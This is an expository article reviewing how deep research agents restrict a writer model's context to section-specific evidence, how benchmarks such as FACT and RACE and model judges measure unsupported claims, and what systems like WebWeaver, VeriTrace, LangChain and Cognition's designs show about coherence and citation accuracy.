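# Restricting a Language Model's Context to Assigned Evidence: Does It Reduce Unsupported Claims?

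## What restricting a writer's context means, and how unsupported claims are counted

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones, and on average they are slightly shorter than an English word. The model's context is all the text available to it in a single call, which consists of the instructions, any source documents, and whatever the model has written so far. Any other information it uses comes from training and is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric memory. A single sentence can draw on both context and parametric memory, and the text doesn't show which of them a fact came from.

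Deep research agents search for sources and then write long reports with citations. The agent in *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) often opens more than 100 web pages, totalling over 100,000 tokens, and often writes reports of more than 20,000 tokens. Developers of such systems have to decide how much of the gathered material the model should have in its context while it writes. In whole-evidence writing, the context includes all the gathered sources, whether the model writes in one pass or several. In restricted writing, the model writes each section with only that section's assigned evidence in context, which is a fixed subset of the sources or extracts from them. Restricted writing is meant to reduce unsupported claims, which are statements that the supplied sources do not back, whether or not they are true. However, it may also make the report less coherent. Sections may contradict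 or repeat one another, or a comparison may be missing because no section had the evidence for both sides.

### One report, written twice

In an invented example, a city wants a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and a search has found twelve sources. Sources 1 to 4 cover prices and running costs, 5 to 8 cover range in winter, and 9 to 12 cover charging and the electricity grid. The report has one section on each of these three subjects. The model writes the first version with all twelve sources in its context. For the second version, its context contains only the four sources on the subject of the section it is writing.

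Suppose the cost section states that an electric bus lasts fifteen years, but none of the twelve sources gives a lifespan. A claim found in no source is the plainest kind of unsupported claim. Restricting the model's context does not rule it out, because a model can invent a number without drawing on any document.

A claim can also come from the wrong source. For example, source 6 describes a trial in which buses lost a third of their range in January. The model might attribute that figure to source 2, a price list, or present it in the cost section as a fact about the city's own fleet. Li and colleagues call the leak of information from one section into another "contextual bleeding." Restriction prevents this error most directly, because the model cannot copy from source 6 while writing about costs if source 6 is not in its context. The model can still confuse sources that it has been given,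 such as sources 1 and 4.

In the winter section, the model writes from memory that lithium is the lightest metal. The claim is true, but no source contains it, so it is unsupported by the definition above. Even harmless claims like this one count because the model can also recall stale or false facts and state them just as confidently. A reader who follows the citations can't tell which are true. Removing eight sources from the context doesn't remove what the model remembers. It might even push the model to rely on memory more if the remaining four are not a sufficient context, one that holds enough to support what the section has to state.

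Finally, source 11 reports that a bus depot waited two years for its grid connection, and the report leaves out the delay. This may be the most serious mistake for the city, yet every sentence in the report could be fully supported. A count of unsupported claims misses omissions because it only covers sentences that were written, which someone can check against a source. Restricting the context can also cause omissions. If source 11 also gives the price of the connection, that price belongs in the cost section, but the model never receives source 11 while writing that section.

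### FACT: statements against pages

Researchers mostly use automatic measures to count such errors in long reports. Two of the best known come from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks that specialists wrote across 22 fields. The first, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), uses a language model as a judge, which extracts each statement in the finished report together with the web address cited for it. When several statements cite the same page for the same fact, the judge keeps only one. A tool then fetches the page's text, and the judge decides, yes or no, whether that text supports the statement.

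If a report yields N_u distinct pairs of statement and cited page, and the page supports the statement in N_s of them, the report's citation accuracy is N_s / N_u, or zero if it cites nothing. The published figure is the average over all tasks. FACT also gives the number of effective citations, which is the average N_s per task.

Suppose the version of the bus report written with all twelve sources makes 30 statements. Of these, 24 cite one page each, and the cited page supports the statement in 18 cases, so citation accuracy is 18/24, or 75%. If the restricted version has only 10 citations and 9 of them support their statements, its accuracy is 90%, but it has half as many supported statements.

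In published tests, systems that score higher on report quality or coverage do not always make better-supported claims. Among the systems that Du and colleagues ran in spring 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, 94%, but fewer than ten effective citations per task and the lowest score for report quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the best reports, with 111 effective citations per task, at 81% accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked research agents to reflect on their own reports and rewrite them, then scored how much of the required content each version covered. LangChain's open-source agent gained between 3 and 4 points of coverage on each of three question sets, but the share of its cited claims that the sources supported fell by 3 to 9 points. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge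 Retrieval Systems*, used questions about absent facts and found that models good at locating facts in documents may still invent facts that are not in them.

### RACE: a report against a reference

An omission has a better chance of showing up in the benchmark's second measure, RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). For each task, a judge model sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It writes specific criteria under each, then scores the report and a strong reference report on every criterion. Weighted sums turn these into two totals, and the result is

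100 × S_target / (S_target + S_reference).

A report that matches the reference scores 50. If the judge gives the bus report 6 out of 10 and the reference 8, the bus report scores 42.9; with a 7, it would score 46.7. Du and colleagues compare each report with a reference because they had found that judges scoring reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. The comparison makes the absolute number hard to interpret, so they advise looking at rankings and proportional differences instead. The number also depends on the judge, so scores from different judges should not be ranked together. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) followed the benchmark's later set-up with GPT-5.5 and reported 55.25 for a system that drafts its sections in separate contexts.

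RACE scores indicate very little about whether a report's claims are supported. None of the four dimensions is accuracy, and the judge does not receive the source pages. Du and colleagues also remove citation formatting from reports before scoring, because long or complicated citations disturb the scores. The invented fifteen-year lifespan might well raise the bus report's RACE score, since the judge can mistake a precise figure for depth.

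### Uncited statements and unsuitable sources

FACT leaves out any statement without a citation, because it starts from pairs of statement and page. Chen and colleagues therefore report a second figure, which divides the supported claims by all claims in the report, cited or not. For the bus report, that is 18/30, or 60%. The two figures can differ much more in practice. On one question set, 63.6% of the cited claims from OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research were supported, but only 28.8% of all its claims were, which implies that fewer than half of its claims had a citation.

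Treating every uncited sentence as a failure is too strict, because writers do not repeat a citation in every sentence. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cited sentence saying that solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories, followed by an uncited sentence attributing the gain to layers of different semiconductors. The second sentence plainly depends on the first. In their method, a model identifies which earlier sentences a claim depends on and checks the claim against the pages cited there. A further claim in the example, that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, cannot be traced to any source.

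*DeepTRACE* (2025) counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources backs it, so a statement with a wrong citation can still count as supported. In the bus report, if two of the six cited statements that failed have support elsewhere among the twelve sources, and so do three of the six uncited ones, seven of the 30 statements are unsupported, or 23%. Depending on the rule, the same report has an error rate of 25%, 40% or 23%, and only the last counts unsupported claims in the sense defined above. A fair comparison of the two versions also has to check both against all twelve sources. Otherwise the restricted version could lose marks for a remembered fact that source 9 happens to support.

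A judge needs to give two verdicts on the lithium sentence, one on its citation and one on the fact itself. The judging prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) requires both. It includes "not cited" as an option for the citation verdict and doesn't allow the judge to use extra sources to improve that verdict.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in finished reports to the component that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the main agent, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors. Only about 31% of those were hallucinations, meaning statements that the agent's input did not fully support. The rest were citation mistakes. A drop in measured errors after a change of context could therefore come from more accurate citations, without any reduction in hallucinations.

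Neither FACT nor RACE measures whether a source is reliable. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and found that 30.6% distorted the source and 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The two faults did not go together. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented what it cited in 42% of cases, while a Claude Haiku model had rates of 30% and 12% respectively. Restricting the context cannot help if one of the section's four assigned sources is poor, and a model that reports that source faithfully gets full marks from FACT.

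### Models as judges

All of these measures depend on a model's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. Du and colleagues compared FACT's judge with people on 100 pairs. It matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. If those rates hold generally, a true accuracy of 80% would be measured as 78.4%, and 90% as 87.2%. Such errors shrink the measured difference between two ways of writing but don't reverse it, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both.

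Other checks found less agreement between judges and people. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts decide whether citations fully supported the claims in scientific reports. The judge agreed with them 69% of the time and was usually more lenient. Hirsch and colleagues had their judge choose among six labels, and it matched people's labels exactly on 76% of 50 sentences.

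Unsupported claims seem hard to catch when the cited source is on the right topic but makes a different point. In legal citation checking, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading models accepted 40% to 63% of such citations. A model restricted to four sources on winter range will probably make its mistakes among those sources, and a judge may accept these more readily than the price list cited for a January trial. Restricted writing could then look better supported than it is. No published figure establishes how large this effect would be.

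A judge model's verdict also depends on what is in its context. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice that a cited technical standard has been replaced by a newer one. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such cases. When it was also given an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without the record and 9 with it. Consistent verdicts can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that some gave highly repeatable verdicts while strongly favouring an answer for its position in the prompt.

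In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), however, five people reviewed a judge's scores and reasoning on 254 criteria, and they found the judge reasonable in 97.5% of their individual verdicts. But accepting a stated reason is easier than reaching the same verdict independently. RACE is fairly reliable for ranking reports. It agreed with experts on 71% of paired comparisons, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another.

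### Three positions

Advocates of restriction, including Li and colleagues, argue that a model makes fewer unsupported claims when its context contains only the evidence for the section it is writing. The opposing view is that the writer needs to see all the sources, because comparisons, contradictions and gaps only show up when the sources are read together. A third view is that checking each finished claim against the sources, and correcting those that fail, matters more than what the context contains.

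Proponents of the first two positions disagree about whether a longer input makes a model use its evidence worse, even when everything in it is relevant, and whether surplus documents lead the model to assert things that no source contains. They also disagree about what happens when someone assigns a writer the wrong four sources, and whether later editing can restore the coherence lost when parts are written separately. The third position depends largely on whether a checker can catch a writer's errors, including the nearly supported claims that judges now let through.

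## The case for giving each section only its own evidence

Advocates of restricted writing point to how much evidence research agents collect. On DeepResearch Bench, WebWeaver extracted an average of about 67,000 tokens of evidence per report, most of it irrelevant to any one section. Li and colleagues argue that irrelevant evidence in the context competes for the model's attention, so the model overlooks details it needs and makes more unsupported claims. They argue that this evidence also ends up in the wrong sections, as when a figure for winter range appears in a section on cost. They compare their system to a person who writes each chapter from the notes for that chapter.

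In the technical sense, attention refers to the weights that a model repeatedly assigns to the tokens already in its context as it computes the next one. Each set of weights adds up to one, so any weight on an irrelevant extract leaves less for other text. This may not matter, because a well-trained model can give irrelevant text a weight close to zero. The argument depends on how well models do this in practice.

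Li and colleagues cite research on the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models tend to use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at its ends, for their point about overlooked details. They cite *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) for their point about leakage between sections. Its abstract describes a dataset and a detector for statements that a long input contradicts or does not support, but does not mention leaks between sections. The citation supports a general worry about long inputs better than the specific claim about leaks.

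Two later papers give further reasons. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026), which mainly presents a method for training search agents but includes a report writer, warns that accumulated search results can fill a model's context before the work is finished, and that surplus material can lead to inconsistent reasoning and misplaced citations. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on traceability. If a writer has only a few chosen quotations in its context, a reader can trace each citation to an exact passage. That benefit would remain even if models handled long inputs perfectly.

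### How WebWeaver assigns and removes evidence

WebWeaver divides the work between a planner and a writer, both language models that alternate between reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. The planner can search, write or revise an outline, or stop. When it searches, another model picks promising pages from their titles and snippets and reads them. From each page, that model produces a short summary, which goes into the planner's context, and detailed evidence, such as quotations and figures, which goes into a store called the memory bank under an identifier. The planner therefore designs the report from summaries.

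It revises the outline as it searches, a little over twice per report on average, and lists the identifiers of extracts under the headings. Li and colleagues give an example about the warning signs of Parkinson's disease and life after deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain. The subsection on the Hoehn and Yahr scale, which grades the disease by stage, lists ten identifiers. The same extract can appear under several headings. Extract 54, about how sudden relief from symptoms unsettles patients' relationships, appears under identity, family and long-term quality of life.

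In the bus report, the planner could likewise list source 11 under both charging and cost, which would give the cost section the price of the grid connection. But the planner would need to be told that source 11 contains a price, and the summary might not mention one.

The writer starts with the outline and access to the memory bank. In the example, it first requests the ten extracts on disease stages by their identifiers, reasons about their content and how to organise the section, and then writes it. The system then removes the extracts from the context and leaves a one-line notice that it has masked them to save space. For the later section on emergencies, the writer requests eleven other extracts, and the cycle repeats until the report is complete. Reports took about 25 writing steps on average. Dividing 67,000 tokens of evidence evenly across those steps gives about 2,700 per step, but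 the true figure is higher because some extracts are used in several sections.

Li and colleagues keep the outline and the earlier sections in the context throughout so that the report reads as one continuous piece, but both can bring in information from outside a section's assigned evidence. This happened in the Parkinson's example. The writer had only the ten extracts on disease stages, but it opened the report with a summary, without citations, that also covered emergencies and life after surgery. It had no source text on either subject. It did have the outline, which includes findings as well as headings, among them a death rate below 0.5% for the operation.

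WebWeaver thus restricts the writer's access to source text more than its access to information. If the planner misreads a summary and puts the mistake in the outline, it can spread to every section. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this writer still scored higher than one with the whole memory bank in its context.

### Tighter boundaries in VeriTrace and SearchArt

VeriTrace narrows the evidence in stages. During the search, a model reads each page for answers to the planner's questions, and the system discards any answer not backed by a word-for-word quotation of 200 to 500 characters. An outline planner then assigns findings to sections and drops any section with too little evidence. Next, a section planner chooses the points to make and ties each to between two and five quotations. At this stage it works from summarised findings and an index of the question each quotation answers, without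 reading the quotations themselves.

The section writer receives the planned points and only the quotations tied to them, not the other quotations assigned to the section. It also receives the end of the report so far, up to 15,000 characters by default, with the citation numbers removed so that it can't copy one into a new sentence. After it writes the section, a simple program deletes any citation number that does not belong to the section's planned points.

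Zhao and colleagues give an example from a report on how the world's wealthiest governments invest, which drew on 594 stored records. In the seventh section, the planner cited source 64 for a point about Norway pausing its decisions on which companies to exclude from investment. Source 64 was not in that section's evidence, so the system removed the number before passing the point to the writer.

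This safeguard checks source numbers but not whether the sources support the points that cite them. If the point about Norway came from source 64, it stayed in the plan with citations that may not support it. Similarly, when the program that checks finished text deletes a sentence's only citation, it leaves the sentence in the report. FACT ignores uncited statements, so measured citation accuracy could rise even if the number of unsupported claims doesn't fall.

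VeriTrace's citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench was 68% with Qwen3.5-27B and 73% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With both models, more than a quarter of citations failed the check, even though the writer had only selected quotations to work from. A writer can still overstate what a quotation says, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully prevent citations from departing from their sources. They list WebWeaver, which restricts the writer's evidence less strictly, at 78%, but it used a different model, so the figures don't show which restriction works better.

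The ablations tested only the parts of the system that guide search and organise findings. They removed four mechanisms, individually and together, and left the writing stages unchanged. No version gave the section writer more quotations than its planned points required, so the effect of that limit is unknown.

One comparison suggests that the tight boundary does not explain VeriTrace's high scores. With all four mechanisms removed and the writing stages intact, its RACE score fell from 52.6 to 49.8, below the 50.8 that WebWeaver scored with the same underlying model. But RACE is a weak measure of whether claims are supported, so the boundary could still have reduced unsupported claims without affecting that score.

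SearchArt instead isolates its writers from one another. Its planner also builds an outline with links to stored evidence, but the system then clears the context completely. A separate writer for each chapter receives the user's request, that chapter's outline and the evidence linked to it. The writers work in parallel, so none has another chapter's text or outline in its context. This prevents both of the ways information can cross between sections in WebWeaver, at least during drafting.

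Afterwards, a model joins all the drafts and makes their style consistent. Ordinary code builds the reference list from the stored records. The description mentions only the drafts as the model's input. If the model sees nothing else, it rewords cited sentences without their evidence and could introduce errors that the isolated writers had avoided.

*SearchArt* contains no ablation of the writing stage. The model's score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 44.7 to 52.6 after training, but this doesn't measure the effect of isolating each chapter's evidence. Neither system's published results show whether limiting the evidence available to each section reduces unsupported claims.

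### Earlier forms, by section and by sentence

Two systems from 2024 had already restricted the material a model writes from, one by section and one by sentence. The first is STORM, which researches a topic and writes a Wikipedia-style article (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*). STORM divides the sources mainly because the full set usually doesn't fit in the model's context. For each section, it retrieves the collected sources closest in meaning to the headings. It writes the sections in parallel, joins them, and has a model delete repetition.

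Limited context length is now a weaker reason for restriction, since Li and colleagues fit WebWeaver's entire memory bank in a model's context for their comparison. The case for restriction therefore depends on attention, leakage and traceability.

Shao and colleagues compared STORM with three simpler systems, two of which searched for sources. One searched for the topic and wrote the whole article from the results. The other also searched for each section title and wrote section by section. The section-by-section system scored higher for coverage (4.70 against 4.08 out of 5) and organisation (4.79 against 4.22). It also had more material, so the gain can't be attributed to dividing the evidence, and neither score measures whether the sources support the claims.

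Experienced Wikipedia editors also reviewed STORM's articles and found, among other problems, that the model invented connections between unrelated facts. This can still happen when sources are retrieved by section, because two unrelated sources can match the same heading.

Li and colleagues argue that STORM brings in irrelevant evidence by matching sources to titles, and that writing sections separately makes their content and style inconsistent. To avoid these problems, WebWeaver links evidence by identifier and writes the sections in order. SearchArt keeps the identifiers but returns to writing sections in parallel, partly for speed.

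The finest division is in *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). Their method begins by selecting the relevant spans, which are short stretches of source text. It then groups the spans so that each group can become one sentence, and writes the sentences one at a time. Formally, the model looks for the sentence that maximises

p(s_{i+1} | s_{1:i}, C_{i+1}),

the probability of the next sentence given all the preceding sentences and its own group of spans. The spans then double as the citation. The version that works by prompting an existing model is less strict than the formula suggests. It marks the chosen spans inside the source documents and cuts off only the text after the last marked span in each document. The rest stays in the context.

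Slobodkin and colleagues compared choosing spans first with ALCE, a method in which the model writes from the documents and cites them as it goes. An automatic test judged whether the cited text supported each sentence. Choosing spans first scored lower on summaries of several documents (79.5% against 88.7%) but much higher on answers to questions (78.7% against 49.8%).

Neither difference is easy to attribute to restriction. ALCE left 27% of the sentences in its answers uncited, which probably explains part of its low score there. In the summaries, its citations averaged 844 tokens per sentence, compared with 93 for the span method, and a longer passage is more likely to contain the needed support. However, the span method's shorter citations more than halved the effort of checking facts.

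A closer comparison comes from a variant of the method in which the model receives all the selected spans marked at once, then plans and writes the whole text in a single call. Support fell to 72.8% in summaries but rose to 89.3% in answers. Giving each sentence only its own spans therefore helped in summaries and hurt in answers, which is evidence against the idea that a narrower focus always improves support. Both tasks involve much shorter texts than a research report, so the result is only weak evidence about sections of a thousand words.

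The five systems differ in how much they write at once and in what else is in the context at the time.

| System described by | Written in one go | Source text in context | Other report text in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Sentence | Documents with the relevant spans marked | All preceding sentences |
| Zhao and colleagues | Section | Quotations tied to the planned points | End of the earlier text, without citation numbers |
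| Li and colleagues | Section | Extracts linked in the outline | Full outline and earlier sections |
| Shao and colleagues | Section | Sources that resemble the headings | No other sections |
| *SearchArt* | Chapter | Extracts linked in the chapter's outline | No other chapters |

Smaller units do not necessarily have stricter boundaries. The sentence-level method leaves the most surrounding source text in place, while SearchArt's chapters are large but fully separate. Results for one design may not hold for another.

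### What would count against the position

A fair test would compare two writers that use the same model, outline and sources, and that both work section by section. One would have only the current section's assigned evidence in its context, and the other would have all the evidence. Judges would check both reports against all the sources. If advocates are right, a smaller share of the restricted writer's claims will be unsupported, and it will make about as many supported claims as the other writer. If the shares are equal, or if the restricted writer improves only by saying less, the advocates are wrong.

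The gap should also grow with the amount of surplus material. It might be too small to measure with the bus report's twelve sources, but it should be easy to see with a hundred pages. If the gap stayed the same size, that would suggest something other than surplus evidence was causing it.

A third writer could help to distinguish competition for attention from leakage. Its context would hold the assigned evidence plus a large amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as medieval pottery. If competition is the main problem, this writer should do about as badly as the one with all the bus sources. If leakage is the main problem, the third writer should do nearly as well as the restricted one, since little in an article on pottery could be mistaken for a fact about buses. Restriction should also then mostly remove claims borrowed from other sections, such as the winter range figure in the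 cost section, and leave invented claims, such as the fifteen-year lifespan, about as common as before.

Another test would keep all the sources in the context but mark the ones assigned to the section, much as Slobodkin and colleagues mark spans. If marking worked as well as removing the other sources, there would be no need to remove them, and the writer could still detect when one of them contradicted its assigned sources.

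## The case for writing with all the evidence in view

People who oppose restricted writing see a report as a single argument whose parts depend on one another. A choice in one section limits the choices in the others, so a writer who can't see the other sections will repeat them, contradict them or miss a connection.

Suppose the cost section of the bus report assumes that the city needs 80 electric buses, one for each diesel bus it retires. The winter section reports that electric buses lose a third of their range in January. Some routes will need extra buses, which raises the total cost and the number of chargers. If three writers work without seeing one another's sections, each section can be faithful to its sources while the total cost given in the report is wrong. FACT, which checks statements one at a time, would miss this error.

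Most of the support for this view comes from developers describing what went wrong in systems they built. Many of those systems used sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model that each do one part of a larger task with their own context.

### LangChain's three designs

LangChain makes software for building applications on language models, and its open-source research agent went through three designs. Martin (2025), who built the agent, gives the fullest account. In the first design, from late 2024, one model call turned the user's request into a list of sections. Workers then researched and wrote all the sections in parallel, and the system joined the results. Martin avoided letting the model call tools for itself, because models were still unreliable at that. Working in parallel made the agent fast, but the reports were sometimes disjoint.

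In the second design, the model could use tools and plan the research flexibly, but each sub-agent still wrote its own section. The reports were still disjoint, which suggests that the cause was the parallel writing rather than the planning. In the third design, the sub-agents only do research, and one model writes the whole report in a single call afterward.

LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (July 2025) reports that this solved the problem. Neither account measures the change. Martin reports that the final design scored 43.5 on DeepResearch Bench, which put it in the top ten at the time, but gives no scores for the two earlier designs.

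The change also gave the writer the findings for every section, the text of the sections it had already written, and control over the structure. Any of these might have made the reports more coherent. LangChain's experience is therefore clearer evidence against writing sections in parallel, as STORM and SearchArt do, than against writing them in order with restricted evidence, as WebWeaver does.

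LangChain's writer doesn't have all the raw sources in its context either. A supervisor model divides the request into subtopics and gives each one to a sub-agent with its own context. The sub-agent searches, then writes a detailed answer with citations, leaving out failed searches and irrelevant pages. The supervisor reads the answers and can request more research. The writer then receives all the sub-agents' answers and a brief describing the request. This hybrid isolates contexts during research, then gives the writer all the findings in condensed form. If a sub-agent misreports a page, the writer can't check the answer against the original.

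The developers isolated the research for reasons that closely resemble the case for restricted writing. They found that a single agent gave worse answers when a request had several subtopics, though they published no figures. In their example, the agent had to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. It received search results about all three companies in one long string and carried them through every later step. It also tended to run fewer searches on each topic before stopping.

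LangChain's developers thus treat mixed evidence as harmful during the search but acceptable during the writing. They may be right, since raw search results contain far more irrelevant text than cleaned findings do. But they don't report how many cleaned findings a writer can be given before mixing them becomes harmful too.

### Cognition's argument from conflicting decisions

Both LangChain accounts refer to an argument from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its co-founder Walden Yan published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan proposes two principles. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work, rather than individual messages. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. Yan would rule out by default any design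 that violates either principle.

In Yan's example, a main agent splits the job of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, between two sub-agents. One misunderstands its task and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game. The main agent then has to combine the two mistaken parts. Sending the original request to both sub-agents would not be enough in a real project, because by then the main agent has read files, asked questions and made choices that affect what each subtask means.

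In a later discussion, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan adds that sub-agents can clash even if they receive the main agent's entire history. Sub-agents working at the same time don't have access to each other's decisions, so they may choose different styles or write the same code twice. Yan therefore prefers agents to work in sequence, each given the full history of what came before.

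A report also contains implicit decisions. The writer of the bus report has to decide how many buses to assume, whether running costs include drivers' wages, and how cold a day must be to count as winter. The sources don't settle these questions, so two writers working in parallel could choose differently even if both had all twelve sources in their contexts. Yan's point about conflicting decisions is therefore a reason to write the sections in order and share the draft, but it doesn't show that every section needs every source. The principle of sharing full records comes closer to showing that, since a research agent's record includes the pages it read.

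Yan accepts that a single context eventually fills up. One remedy is to have a second model compress the history into its main events and decisions. Cognition trained a model to do this, and Yan warns that it is hard to do well. Another remedy is to settle on a plan at the start, so that the system doesn't have to keep compressing and passing on information. WebWeaver's outline serves much the same purpose.

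Yan was writing about software, where conflicting parts can make the whole product unusable. Sections of a report can conflict and still be useful individually. However, Chase (2025), who runs LangChain, argues in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that the important difference is between reading and writing, whatever the subject. Agents can read in parallel fairly safely, but conflicting choices are hard to reconcile once agents have written them into code or prose. Chase points out that Anthropic's research system also has sub-agents gather material and a single main agent write the report in one call.

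Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work only where the contexts can be separate. Market research on Asia and on Europe can proceed independently, while agents that often need to update one another should stay together. By that standard, whether to divide a report depends on its subject. A directory of twenty companies could have a different writer for each company, but the bus report could not be divided among three writers because range affects cost.

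In April 2026, Cognition revised its position in a new post, which accepts a narrower class of multi-agent systems where several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of the post, describes a second agent that reviews Devin's code without access to the context in which Devin wrote it, a departure from the principle of full sharing. The reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of them are severe.

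Part of Cognition's explanation is that models make worse decisions in long contexts, such as the one a coding agent accumulates over hours of work. ZenML gives no figure for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, so the size of the benefit is unknown. However, Devin uses its own, fuller context to discard the reviewer's objections that conflict with the user's instructions.

Cognition also now lets a manager agent divide week-long projects among other agents. The company says it has not solved how one agent can tell the others about a discovery that should change their work. The writers of the bus report would face the same problem when the one writing the winter section found the loss of range.

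None of these accounts includes a controlled comparison. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, but on tasks other than report writing. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget constant and varied only how the agents coordinated and how capable the models were. Their conclusion, stated in the title, suggests that a design that helped a weaker model may not be worth keeping for a stronger one.

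### A shared record in a cybersecurity system

The closest example to a long report is the system described by Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which writes security assessments for small organisations. They first gave one model an organisation's entire questionnaire and asked it for a complete assessment. Each section looked reasonable, but the sections did not agree. The model rated one threat as highly likely two pages after describing the relevant weakness as adequately mitigated. Its recommendations did not account for budget limits it had noted at the beginning. This counts against the case against restriction, because the model contradicted itself even with everything in its context.

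Gupta and colleagues then divided the work among several agents, one each for threats, existing protections, risk scores and recommendations. In early versions, each agent received only the previous agent's output. The recommendation agent therefore could not see the organisation's profile, and it proposed measures that the organisation clearly could not carry out. They fixed this by giving the agents a shared record that each could read and add to.

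They credit this change with a larger gain in quality than anything else they tried, but acknowledge that they ran no controlled ablation comparing the shared record, the earlier chain of agents and the single model on identical inputs. They were also rewriting the agents' instructions during development, which could account for part of the improvement. Three security specialists later assessed a 15-person company that the finished system also assessed. Their severity ratings matched the system's in 18 of 21 cases, but that agreement doesn't isolate the effect of the shared record.

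The record holds the organisation's profile and the agents' conclusions, such as risk scores and gaps in protection. Before each agent runs, the system retrieves the relevant passages from published security standards and tells the agent to cite nothing else. The agents therefore share their conclusions, but each receives only the source passages retrieved for it, as in WebWeaver. Even so, in the main case study, a check against the stored standards caught seven references to security controls that do not exist.

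A shared record also takes up more of the context at each stage. When Gupta and colleagues ran the system on a computer that allowed only 4,096 tokens of context, all 30 attempts failed because the record outgrew the limit by the third or fourth agent. The successful case study had a limit of 128,000 tokens. The system still needs a final agent to check for contradictions between sections, so sharing the record presumably doesn't prevent them all.

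### Which parts of a report need the raw sources

Much of a report's coherence depends more on the draft than on the sources. A writer needs a record of the points in earlier sections to avoid repeating them, and the outline or a short list of assumptions to use the same fleet size throughout. Adding eight more sources to its context would not provide this information.

An introduction or conclusion can draw mainly on the finished sections, although each retelling can lose a qualification. For example, "Buses in one trial lost a third of their range in January" might become "electric buses lose a third of their range in winter." A writer with the original passage could catch this, but would need only the passages behind the claims being repeated.

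A section that makes a planned comparison needs evidence on both sides of it. For example, a section comparing the cost per kilometre of diesel and electric buses in January needs the running costs in source 2 and the trial in source 6. The planner can assign both sources to that section and leave out the other ten.

Unplanned connections between sources are harder to provide for. Suppose source 3, a manufacturer's brochure filed under prices, gives a range of 300 kilometres, while the trial in source 6 measured 200. A summary of the brochure would probably cover the price and omit the range. Only a model that had read both documents in detail could notice the conflict. WebWeaver's planner works from summaries, and LangChain's writer works from condensed answers, so either system could miss it. This is the best argument for keeping the raw sources in view. But a planner that had read the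 full documents could notice the conflict and record it in the outline, so the writer wouldn't have to find it.

Statements about what is missing also depend on the whole collection. A writer given four of twelve sources can't truthfully say that the collection gives no lifespan for an electric bus unless it, or another part of the system, has searched the other eight. A keyword search for "lifespan" might miss a source that gives the figure as "years in service".

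Even for these tasks, a model with all the sources in its context can miss a contradiction, as the single model in the cybersecurity project did in its own text. How often current models would catch one depends on how well they handle long inputs. A possible compromise is to start each section with its assigned evidence and let the writer look up other sources when it needs them. However, the writer would need some sign that another source was relevant, and it would have none that a brochure filed under prices contradicts a winter trial.

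## The case for checking claims instead of restricting what the writer sees

The third position is that what the writer sees matters less than how the system handles each claim. On this view, developers should tell the model what to do when evidence is missing, train it to decline when it has no answer, and check its claims against the sources. An instruction or a check might prevent an invented figure, such as the bus report's fifteen-year lifespan, that restricting the context can't rule out.

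### Instructions and training

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on questions that the supplied material only partly covered. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to do so cut these rates to zero and 6%. With that instruction, the Llama model also withheld answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

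Before the instruction, both models also added unsupported claims to about a quarter of the covered parts. This is probably the more common danger in a report, where a section usually has some evidence and the model adds an extra detail. The judge model was worst at recognising these additions, so the instruction may have removed fewer of them than the results suggest.

*PEN-STACK* (2026) found a similar effect when models had no evidence. Three models asked to plan genome edits without tools invented 97% to 100% of the required quantities. Explicit coaching against fabrication reduced this to zero for two models and to 2.1% for the third. Neither test shows whether such an instruction still works when a model is 20,000 tokens into a report.

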